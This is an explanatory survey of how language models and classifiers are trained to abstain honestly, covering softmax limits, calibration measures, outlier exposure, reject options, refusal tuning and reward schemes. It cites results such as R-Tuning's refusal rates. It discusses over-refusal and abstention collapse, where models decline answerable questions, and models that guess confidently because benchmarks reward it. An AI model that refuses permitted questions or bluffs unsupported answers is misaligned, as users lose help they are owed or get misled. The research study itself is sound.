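# Does Teaching Models to Be Unsure on Nonsense Lead to Honest Abstention?

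## What honest abstention requires

In machine learning, abstention means declining to answer. A language model may reply "I don't know" or ask for a missing detail, and an image classifier may return "invalid" instead of a label. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and counts hedged or partial replies as milder forms. This definition doesn't specify why the system abstains.

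Abstention is honest only if the system declines because it lacks grounds for an answer, and answers when it has them. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition on the Analects of Confucius: an honest model answers questions when it knows the answer and admits when it does not. A model that declines every question meets only half of this definition.

Developers want to teach all of honest abstention, and nonsense is an easy source of training examples. Noise and shuffled words have no right answer, so developers can produce them in any quantity and train a model to be unsure on them, either by lowering its confidence or by making "I don't know" the target reply. They hope the model will then abstain wherever it lacks grounds for an answer, including on fluent questions that look nothing like noise. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the nonsense.

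### From scores to answers

A classifier assigns each input to one label from a fixed list. For a film review, the labels might be positive, negative and neutral. A neural network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the standard form, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the probability of label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the labels, where z_k is the logit for label k. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier predicts the label with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.936, is its confidence.

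Two properties of softmax make abstention harder. First, the probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". With N labels, the least confident it can be is 1/N on each. Second, softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three scores above leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input with strong evidence for every label can produce the same output as an input with no evidence for any. A designer who wants abstention can have the system decline whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, or can add a reject option, an extra label such as "invalid". The system can also defer to a person, as in Guo and colleagues' example of a diagnosis network that should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

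A language model uses softmax to assign a probability to each token in its vocabulary, where tokens are words or fragments of words. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces "I don't know" the same way as any other text, when training has made those tokens likely after that sort of question. Training has to link the phrase to a lack of knowledge, because nothing in the mechanism does.

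Much of ordinary training works against honest abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most popular tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

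Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same rule on a different scale (1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one, zero for abstaining). They caution that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates p well. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term self-knowledge for what the rule does not provide, the ability to recognize what one knows and what one does not.

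Nobody can simply look up what a model knows, so Yang and colleagues use a behavioral definition, under which a model knows the answer to a question if it reliably gives the correct answer over repeated tries. This is a workable substitute, though a model may hold a fact that it produces under one wording of the question but not another.

### Five kinds of input

A nonsense input has no correct answer because its meaning is gone or was never there. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) defines this formally. Let f be an ideal judge that gives every proper input its correct label. A destructive transformation turns an input x into a new input x′ for which f(x′) is undefined, so no label applies. One such transformation sorts words alphabetically, turning "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" into "back certain distinctions imperative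 in is looking making on past the". The task in this case is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. Gupta and colleagues reject even the label "unrelated" for the scrambled words because they do not form a sentence.

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the usual method, which is to make a small change to an ordinary example, chosen as the worst possible change of its size, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In the standard example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone slightly alters the pixels. The change does not have to be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. Unlike a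 scramble, the altered photograph has a correct label, so abstaining on it is better than answering "gibbon" but worse than answering "panda".

An out-of-scope input is a sensible request that the system doesn't support. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019) describes a personal finance assistant that can report a balance or move money between accounts. A user types "how are my sports teams doing". The request is clear, and another assistant could answer it. Such requests are inevitable because few users know exactly what a system supports.

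An unanswerable question is well formed, but nobody could answer it as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test set for abstention, gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner left out, so a good response is to ask for it. The paper sorts reasons to abstain into six scenarios: no agreed answer exists, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intent is unclear. Out-of-date information fits this definition less well than the rest, because someone with current information could answer.

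Honest abstention fits unknown questions more naturally than nonsense ones. An unknown question has an answer that a particular model does not know. Kalai and colleagues use the example of Kalai's own birthday, which his family could supply. A model whose training text contained the date once or not at all cannot work it out from other birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. Einstein's birthday is the same sort of question, but it appears so often in print that large models seldom get it wrong. Which questions count as unknown therefore depends on the model.

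Some questions are hard to classify as either unanswerable or simply beyond the model's knowledge. A question about an invented person is strictly unanswerable, because it presupposes someone who does not exist. But the model can't easily distinguish it from a question about an obscure real person, and the wording doesn't indicate whether the person exists. For this reason, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, classify questions about fictional novels under the limits of the model's knowledge.

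Another term, out-of-distribution, can apply to any of the five kinds. It describes data from a different source or of a different type than the training examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reviews many methods for detecting such data. Scrambled words are out-of-distribution for a system that has seen only ordinary sentences, but an unknown question usually is not, at least in its form. The question about Kalai's birthday reads just like the question about Einstein's, so a detector of strange-looking text would not flag it.

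### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

Language models may refuse a request because it lies beyond what they know or because complying would break a norm about harm, privacy or policy. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of refusal using matched questions on the same topic. For example, a model should give a knowledge-based refusal when asked for a fictional person's phone number and a safety-based refusal when asked for a real person's private number. Each question is paired with a harmless one that the model should answer, such as a request for a public number.

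Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance can read alike. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would serve for both phone numbers, so a count of such replies mixes the two grounds. A model with heavy safety training might decline many questions and still bluff about every birthday. Wen and colleagues divide the grounds for abstention into problems with the query, limits of the model's knowledge and conflicts with human values, and in their scheme a failure on any one is enough for full abstention. Honest abstention concerns the first two. A safety refusal can be proper even when the model has excellent grounds for an answer, as with instructions for picking a lock.

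### The basic measures

Calibration is the match between confidence and success. In Guo and colleagues' example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size.

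Calibration alone does not make a system useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration also doesn't apply directly to nonsense inputs, because no label is right and there is no success rate to compare with confidence. For these inputs, Gupta and colleagues ask only that confidence fall close to 1/N, where N is the number of labels.

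An invented example illustrates the remaining measures. A system receives 1,000 questions. It could answer 700 correctly and should abstain on the other 300. It abstains on 240 of the 300 and answers the remaining 60 incorrectly. Of the 700, it answers 540 correctly and abstains on 160.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong, here 60 of 600, or 10%. Terven and colleagues note that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined risk. Such a system scores zero on their scoring rule, which makes it a useful baseline. The system in the example scores above this baseline at a confidence target of 0.85 and below it at 0.95, because 90% of its answers are right.

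Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the system abstains, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Over-refusal is the share of questions the system could have answered correctly that it declines, here 160 of 700, or about 23%. Yang and colleagues measure over-refusal as the share of questions the model answered correctly before honesty training that it declines afterwards.

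Kirichenko and colleagues use precision to check for the same fault. Precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, here 240 of 400, or 60%. It depends heavily on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If answerable questions became ten times as common and the system abstained on each kind at the same rate as before, over-refusal would stay at 23% while precision fell to about 13%. A test set with many unanswerable questions can therefore make a cautious system look better than it will to its users.

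AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks one group above another. In the version that Terven and colleagues use, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Researchers use the same measure for other pairs of groups, such as in-scope and out-of-scope requests. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every confidence score would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the test data, but someone still has to find it, and it may change when the inputs do.

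### Two models that agree in training

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 trivia questions that a model can answer. She leaves half of them unchanged, with their correct answers as targets. She thoroughly shuffles the words in the other half and makes "I don't know" the target. Two models finish this training with perfect scores, and both abstain on every newly shuffled question she tries.

Two models can give identical outputs on the training questions even if one abstains because the word order is odd and the other because it looks for support for an answer and finds none. The training score cannot distinguish them, and neither can a test on more questions of the same kind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the general problem with the toy task of telling stars from moons. If the stars in the training pictures are always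 larger and in certain corners, rules based on shape, size and position all fit the data. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish these rules.

The developer needs questions in which odd wording and lack of support come apart.

| New question | Word-order model | Support model |
|---|---|---|
| "Where did the chemist Odalie Brennick study?" (fluent, invented person) | Names a university | Abstains |
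| "France, the capital of it, which city be that?" (odd wording, known answer) | Abstains | Answers "Paris" |
| "How much of a 5 mg/kg drug does my dog need?" (fluent, weight missing) | Gives a dose | Asks for the weight |

A test of honest abstention needs both the question about Odalie Brennick, who is invented, and the oddly worded question about Paris. A model that declines everything would pass the first, and a model that answers everything would pass the second. Itai and colleagues get a similar contrast from pairs of questions that share a template, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", which asks about an invented novel, and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Word order cannot explain a difference in how a model responds to the two questions, but the titles could if invented titles tend to sound invented.

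Shuffling does not always destroy a question's meaning, which complicates the example. Most people can recover the question from "France of capital the is what", and a model might too. If the developer requires "I don't know" there, she penalizes the support model for finding support for an answer, and the training favors the word-order model. The two models tie only if the shuffled questions have no recoverable meaning.

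Shuffling breaks the link between a question and whatever the model has stored about its subject, so a model might learn to abstain whenever that link is weak. That model would also pass both of the main tests, since it would decline to discuss Odalie Brennick and still name Paris. But it would try to answer a question about what Albert Einstein ate on his tenth birthday when it should abstain, because Einstein is familiar even though that fact is missing. It might also decline a question about Brennick's education when the user has just pasted in a paragraph that answers it.

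Researchers hold three corresponding views of what models learn from nonsense. The first is that the lesson transfers, so the model learns to check whether it has grounds for an answer and keeps checking when the input looks nothing like the training nonsense. The second is that the model learns a surface cue, so it recognizes the form of that nonsense and answers everything else as readily as before. The third is that the model learns to detect unfamiliarity, so it abstains when its stored knowledge connects poorly with what the input mentions, whether or not an answer is available.

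## How models are taught to be unsure

The three views agree on how developers train a model but disagree about what it learns. In most of the methods below, the developer chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model's output on a training example gets worse. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The loss determines the best output for each training input but has no term for any other input. Many rules fit the training examples, and the model's behavior on other inputs depends on which one it learned.

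The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, 0.02 when it is 0.98, and zero only when it is 1. Softmax never quite reaches 1, so the network can always lower the loss a little more by pushing the logits further apart. Unless something counteracts this, the network becomes more and more confident on examples it already gets right.

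### Penalties on ordinary examples

The mildest correction involves no nonsense at all. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, add a confidence penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and ln N when each of N labels has 1/N. The new loss is

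L = −ln p(y) − βH(p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimizes L, so subtracting entropy rewards a more even spread.

A film-review classifier with three labels might output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), where the first label is correct. Cross-entropy pushes the 0.98 up and the entropy term pushes it down, and the two balance at this output if β is about 0.22. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the correct label gets only about 0.68, and at β = 0.1, when it gets more than 0.999. Pereyra and colleagues tuned β for each task and chose values from 0.1 to 2.5. They also suggest keeping the entropy term weak early in training, or applying it only when entropy drops below a threshold, because developers usually want fast learning at first and protection from overfitting later.

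Label smoothing changes the target instead. The developer takes a small share of the probability, say 0.1, from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With three labels the target becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), and cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs exactly that.

Pereyra and colleagues connect the two methods through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on their order. Label smoothing amounts to adding a multiple of KL(u‖p) to the loss, where u is the even spread and p is the model's output. The confidence penalty amounts to adding a multiple of KL(p‖u), which equals ln N − H(p). KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any label's probability approaches zero, while KL(p‖u) never exceeds ln N.

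Both methods make the model slightly less confident on examples that have a right answer, including easy ones. They are meant to reduce overfitting, and neither loss includes inputs without a right answer. Neither method prevents a network from lowering its confidence equally on all inputs, which would leave its AUROC unchanged.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do add inputs that don't belong to the task. They take a trained classifier and train it a little longer on two collections at once, the ordinary labeled examples and a large set of outliers. For one classifier of film reviews, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. The loss is

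L = (average of −ln p(y) over ordinary examples) + λ × (average of −(1/N) Σ ln p_i over outliers)

The second average is the cross-entropy between the even spread and the model's output. Suppose the film-review classifier receives a sentence about the geology of Norway and outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The loss is −(ln 0.98 + ln 0.01 + ln 0.01)/3, or about 3.08. An even spread gives the minimum loss, ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss is the same whether the 0.98 is on "positive" or "negative". Hendrycks and colleagues looked for values of the weight λ that barely affected accuracy on the ordinary task, and chose 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

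Entropy regularization is a near relative. Gupta and colleagues apply it to their scrambled sentences, with the loss

L = (cross-entropy on valid examples) − λ × (entropy on invalid examples)

The minus sign rewards higher entropy on invalid inputs. The paper's printed formula has a plus sign, which would reward certainty, but its stated aim is to make the model less certain. The method applies the confidence penalty to nonsense instead of ordinary examples, much as outlier exposure applies label smoothing's extra term to outliers.

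Both losses are lowest when the model spreads probability evenly across the labels, but outlier exposure pushes a confident model toward that spread much harder than entropy regularization does. When the model outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and λ = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the largest logit is about 0.65 for outlier exposure and 0.09 for entropy regularization. If the model puts 0.9998 on one label and splits the rest between the other two, the slopes are about 0.67 and 0.002. Entropy regularization is therefore slow to correct a model that starts out extremely confident on nonsense.

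What would a perfect learner output after outlier exposure? Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the answer. Let q be the probability that an input came from the ordinary data and not from the outliers, where λ acts as the assumed ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs. The ideal probability for label y is

q × (probability of y if the input is ordinary) + (1 − q)/N

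Suppose q is 0.4 and the labels would have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 if the text were a review. The ideal output is then (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). An ambiguous text that is certainly a review could produce the same output. The top probability therefore combines doubt about whether the input belongs to the task with doubt about which label fits.

As Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, the formula gives q a definite value only where the ordinary data or the outliers have some density. Elsewhere, the model's output doesn't affect the loss, which leaves a gap in the method. A developer could choose outliers that cover every possible input, as uniform noise does for images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that telling photographs from noise gives little useful information about photographs of other things. Their results also describe an ideal learner. A real network trains on finite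 samples, so its outputs depend partly on its built-in tendencies.

Even on the training inputs, the loss rewards the right output whatever the reason for it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a network may find easy cues that separate the two collections. If all the reviews were in lower case and the Wikipedia sentences were not, a network could minimize the outlier term by checking for capital letters.

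### The reject option

An even spread is an awkward way to express "none of these", so a developer can instead add an extra label, "invalid", and train with ordinary cross-entropy on N + 1 labels. The loss on each nonsense input is then −ln p(invalid), which approaches zero as p(invalid) approaches one. In the example above, Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis gives an ideal output of 0.36, 0.02 and 0.02 for the three sentiments and 0.60 for "invalid". The "invalid" probability represents doubt about whether the text is a review at all, so an ambiguous review and an encyclopedia sentence no longer get similar outputs.

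The extra label leaves the same gap as outlier exposure. The loss requires "invalid" on the nonsense in the training set and one of the normal labels on the ordinary examples. It doesn't determine where the border between the two lies, or which side an unfamiliar but sensible request falls on.

A model can decline to answer whenever its confidence is below a threshold, which requires no new label and no nonsense in training. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the most likely label has probability m, answering has an average loss of 1 − m, so Chow's rule is to reject whenever m is below 1 − c. With three labels, m is never below 1/3, so a system that follows the rule never rejects if c is above 2/3. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*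 (2023) states the rule for any number of labels and lets c vary with the input, which would suit a clinic where a second opinion is cheap for some patients and slow for others.

Chow's rule can make the right decision with inexact probabilities, as long as the errors don't move an input across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8 and a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore a little too strict in objecting that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. However, a badly overconfident network may make many errors that move inputs across the threshold.

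Chow's rule also makes a more basic assumption, that one of the labels is right, and nonsense violates it. For scrambled words, m has no true value to estimate, but softmax still produces a number. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model can't reliably recover the right label, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, and it rejects nonsense only if the network's confidence happens to be low there, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

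Hendrickx and colleagues also sort systems by how the rejecting part relates to the predicting part. A separate filter examines the input before the predictor runs. Designers can attach one to any existing model, but it can't see the model's confidence, so it usually rejects only novel inputs. A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output, as a confidence threshold does. In an integrated design, such as the extra "invalid" label, a single model learns both jobs, and each affects the other during training. Designers can also combine these approaches. Gupta and colleagues add a threshold after entropy regularization because that method has no "invalid" output, and they choose the threshold by trying values between 1/N and 1 on held-out data.

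### Refusal tuning

A language model can already produce "I don't know", so refusal tuning needs no new label. It needs examples in which those words are the right reply. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Put every training question to the model and record its answer.
2. Compare each answer with the reference answer.
3. Keep the reference answer as the target where the two match, and make "I don't know" the target where they don't.
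4. Train the model further on the relabeled questions.

The last step again uses cross-entropy loss, averaged over the tokens of the target reply, not those of the question. At each position, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the next target token, given the question and the reply tokens before it.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) explain in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning supplies the correct answer to every question, including questions about facts the model never learned. This trains the model to give specific answers it has no basis for, and gives it no practice in admitting ignorance. Relabeling removes those unsupported answers from the training targets.

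Unlike the basic recipe, the main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in every example and adds a follow-up asking whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The model is trained to answer "I am sure" for questions it got right and "I am unsure" for the others. Zhang and colleagues treat replacing the answer as a variant. When the model got a question wrong, keeping the correct answer teaches it a fact it lacked while also teaching it to be unsure of that fact, so the label is out of date if the model learns the fact.

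Another variant, R-Tuning-U, needs no reference answers to decide which questions are uncertain. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and Zhang and colleagues compute the entropy of the answers. Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero, a split of five, three and two gives about 1.03, and ten different answers give ln 10, or about 2.30. They label the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". Because this cutoff is relative, a model that could answer nearly every question correctly would still be trained to express uncertainty on half of them. Entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently, since ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy.

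Sorting questions by a single attempt misclassifies some of them. If a model guesses blindly on 1,000 questions with four options each, it gets about 250 right, and the recipe treats those 250 as known. If the model slips on a question it usually answers correctly, the recipe treats that question as unknown. Repeated attempts would reduce both errors but require more computation.

Unlike the methods described so far, refusal tuning sorts well-formed questions by whether the model answers them correctly, so two models trained on the same set would get different labels. On the training questions, the model is rewarded for saying "I don't know" to each one it missed and giving the correct answer to each one it got right. This doesn't determine which property of the questions the model uses to tell them apart. If most of the misses happen to concern chemistry, the model can reduce the loss by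 declining chemistry questions or questions with rare names. It can also do so by checking whether it has the knowledge to support an answer, if it is capable of such a check. The same is true when a developer skips the sorting and pairs "I don't know" with shuffled questions, except that word order is an even easier property to find.

### Rewards for answering and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a grader gives each reply a reward, and training makes replies that score above the average for their question more likely. This doesn't require a target text for each question. The developer's main decision is what reward to give a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

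Rewarding a model the way most tests are graded, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, encourages guessing, because a guess might earn a point and an abstention can't. Kalai and colleagues state that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test taker believes about the right answer. In their hypothetical example, a model that signals its uncertainty correctly and never invents facts scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses when unsure.

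Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search is inconclusive. A developer who uses the same scores as training rewards directly trains the model to guess.

The remedy is to make errors cost more than abstentions. Under the rule that Terven and colleagues use (1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error, 0 for abstaining), a model with probability p of being right earns this much on average by answering:

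p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(−t) = p − t

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so a single error cancels between five and six correct answers. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.05 on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.15. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of c = 1 − t, written in terms of rewards.

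Other researchers use different numbers for the same idea. If a right answer pays r, a wrong one w and an abstention a, answering pays when p exceeds (a − w)/(r − w). Several sets of rewards that look quite different therefore share a threshold:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
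| 1 | −5.67 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets the reward at 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and varies the penalty λ for a wrong answer. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, where the threshold is about 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varies the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a developer who uses the common rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining has chosen a threshold of 0.5, perhaps without meaning to. It proposes a reward for abstaining that is 1 when all of the model's attempts at a question fail and falls to 0 when half of them succeed.

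*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an abstention token, in effect a reject option, to the model's vocabulary. The model can choose this token at any point in its reasoning, and generation then stops and the system refuses or passes the question on. The token earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that reward is the threshold for answering, because abstaining earns more on average when the model's chance of being right is below it.

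Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the instructions, so that a single model can be the best at every threshold. If the penalty for errors is unstated, its size determines whether a model that abstains often outscores one that rarely does. Terven and colleagues also include the threshold in the prompt during training, so that the model can learn to answer more freely when the penalty is small.

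These calculations describe a model that already acts on its chances of being right. Training has to produce that behavior by comparing sampled replies, which can go wrong even when the rewards are sound. Suppose t is 0.85 and a model writes eight replies to a hard question, six of them wrong and two "I don't know". Terven and colleagues measure each reply against the average of the other seven, so each abstention scores about +0.73 and each wrong answer about −0.24, and abstaining becomes more likely. That is appropriate for this question, but the update changes the same weights the model uses to answer every other question. *KARL* (2026) finds that under the fixed 1, −1 and 0 scheme, groups containing only errors and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining, and it warns of "abstention collapse". Once all eight replies to a question are "I don't know", they score the same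 and the comparison provides no signal, even if the model could have answered correctly.

On the training questions, the reward favors answering when p is above t and abstaining when p is below it. It doesn't specify how the model should estimate p, on those questions or any others, and a habit such as declining all chemistry questions can still get a good average reward if the model is weak at chemistry. Nonsense questions help only a little with this. Every answer to a thoroughly shuffled question is wrong, so p is zero and abstaining is best at any positive t, whether 0.1 or 0.99. Such questions can teach a model to produce "I don't know", but it can learn where the threshold lies only from questions it has some chance of getting right.

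## The view that the lesson transfers

On the first view, a model trained on enough varied examples with no right answer learns to be cautious in general. If a film-review classifier's only nonsense examples are shuffled reviews, it can learn a rule about word order. If the developer adds recipes, court transcripts and weather reports, it is hard to find one feature of form that identifies them all. But none of them gives grounds for a verdict on a film, so the classifier can cover them all with one rule, which is to be unsure when those grounds are missing. It must still label the ordinary reviews in the training set, which keeps it from being unsure about everything.

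Researchers who hold this view describe the lesson in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues say a classifier learns a more conservative concept of the ordinary data, which lets it detect new kinds of anomaly. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on any particular task. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, make the most ambitious claim, arguing that language models can learn from unanswerable math problems to reason about whether they have enough information, and that this ability carries over to factual questions.

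### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the first large test of the idea in 2018. They exposed classifiers to one collection of outliers and then measured confidence on others. For classifiers of small photographs, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was scraped from the web. For larger photographs, they came from ImageNet-22K, which covers about 22,000 classes, and for text, they were sentences from Wikipedia.

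The test outliers came from other sources. The images included random noise, computer-generated blobs, close-ups of textures and photographs of scenes. The text included restaurant reviews, image captions and emails. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from the training outliers any image that also appeared in the test collections. They chose the weight λ using another set of outliers, such as photographs cut into 16 patches and rearranged, so they did not tune the method to the test. For the small photographs, though, they removed matching images and not every image of the same subject, so taking out one picture of a truck would leave thousands of other trucks in a collection that size.

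The table gives average results for five classifiers. A false alarm is an ordinary input that the system flags as an outlier when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers (90% for the two text tasks).

| Ordinary task | False alarms, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 34.9% → 9.5% | 0.893 → 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 62.7% → 38.5% | 0.731 → 0.879 |
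| Places365 (scenes, 365 classes) | 63.5% → 28.2% | 0.665 → 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics of posts) | 42.4% → 4.9% | 0.827 → 0.977 |
| TREC (types of question) | 43.5% → 0.8% | 0.821 → 0.993 |

Both measures compare outliers with ordinary inputs, so a classifier that became less confident about everything would not score better on either. Accuracy fell only slightly, with the error rate on CIFAR-10 rising from 5.16% to 5.27%.

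Some of the transfer was to outliers very different from those used in training. When a house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs was tested on icons and emojis, false alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The method did much worse when the outliers resembled the images the classifier was trained to label. When the scene classifier had to detect scenes from 69 categories outside its list, false alarms stayed at about 87% and AUROC rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. The CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, with AUROC going from 0.754 to 0.757. Exposure seems to have made the scene classifier much better at detecting pictures that aren't scenes, but hardly better at detecting scenes it has no label for. That is a problem for the hope that this training will lead to honest abstention, because an unknown question resembles a known one much more than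 an emoji resembles a house number.

### Which outliers worked

Hendrycks and colleagues made the simplest kind of outliers by adding noise to ordinary photographs, but the classifier memorized the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. Another group used an image generator to make outliers close to the ordinary data, with mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 32.3% with no outliers, 37.3% with generated ones and 11.8% after further training on real photographs.

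The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to 10 classes of outliers from CIFAR-100 scored 78.5% on the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how cleanly a detector picks out outliers. The score rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Cutting 80 Million Tiny Images to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference. The exact source was not critical either, since books from Project Gutenberg worked about as well as Wikipedia for the film-review classifier.

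*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the lesson to transfer. It proves that a more semantically diverse set of training outliers lowers an upper bound on the detector's error. Lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a lower error in any particular case, and the paper notes that diverse outliers are expensive to collect. Variety within one type of material may also not be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure helped on most collections of new outliers but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and that it reduced accuracy on altered images of the ordinary classes.

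Training on outliers close to the ordinary data made the text detectors much better, because these outliers left fewer easy cues to exploit. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the most difficult outliers, the detector improved on the hardest anomalies and became slightly worse at detecting plain noise. So a developer can't replace varied outliers with a small set of hard ones.

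### From unknown questions to unanswerable ones

Language models allow a different test of transfer, because a model can be trained to abstain for one reason and tested on questions that call for abstention for another. Zhang and colleagues trained models on questions that have answers, and marked the ones the model got wrong as "unsure". They then tested the tuned models on three sets of unanswerable questions not used in training. FalseQA contains 2,365 questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC contains 2,078 questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. The third set is the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

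These are the refusal rates for LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters:

| Test set | Untuned | Fine-tuned on answers only | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.6% |
| NEC | 2.0% | 20.6% | 99.2% |
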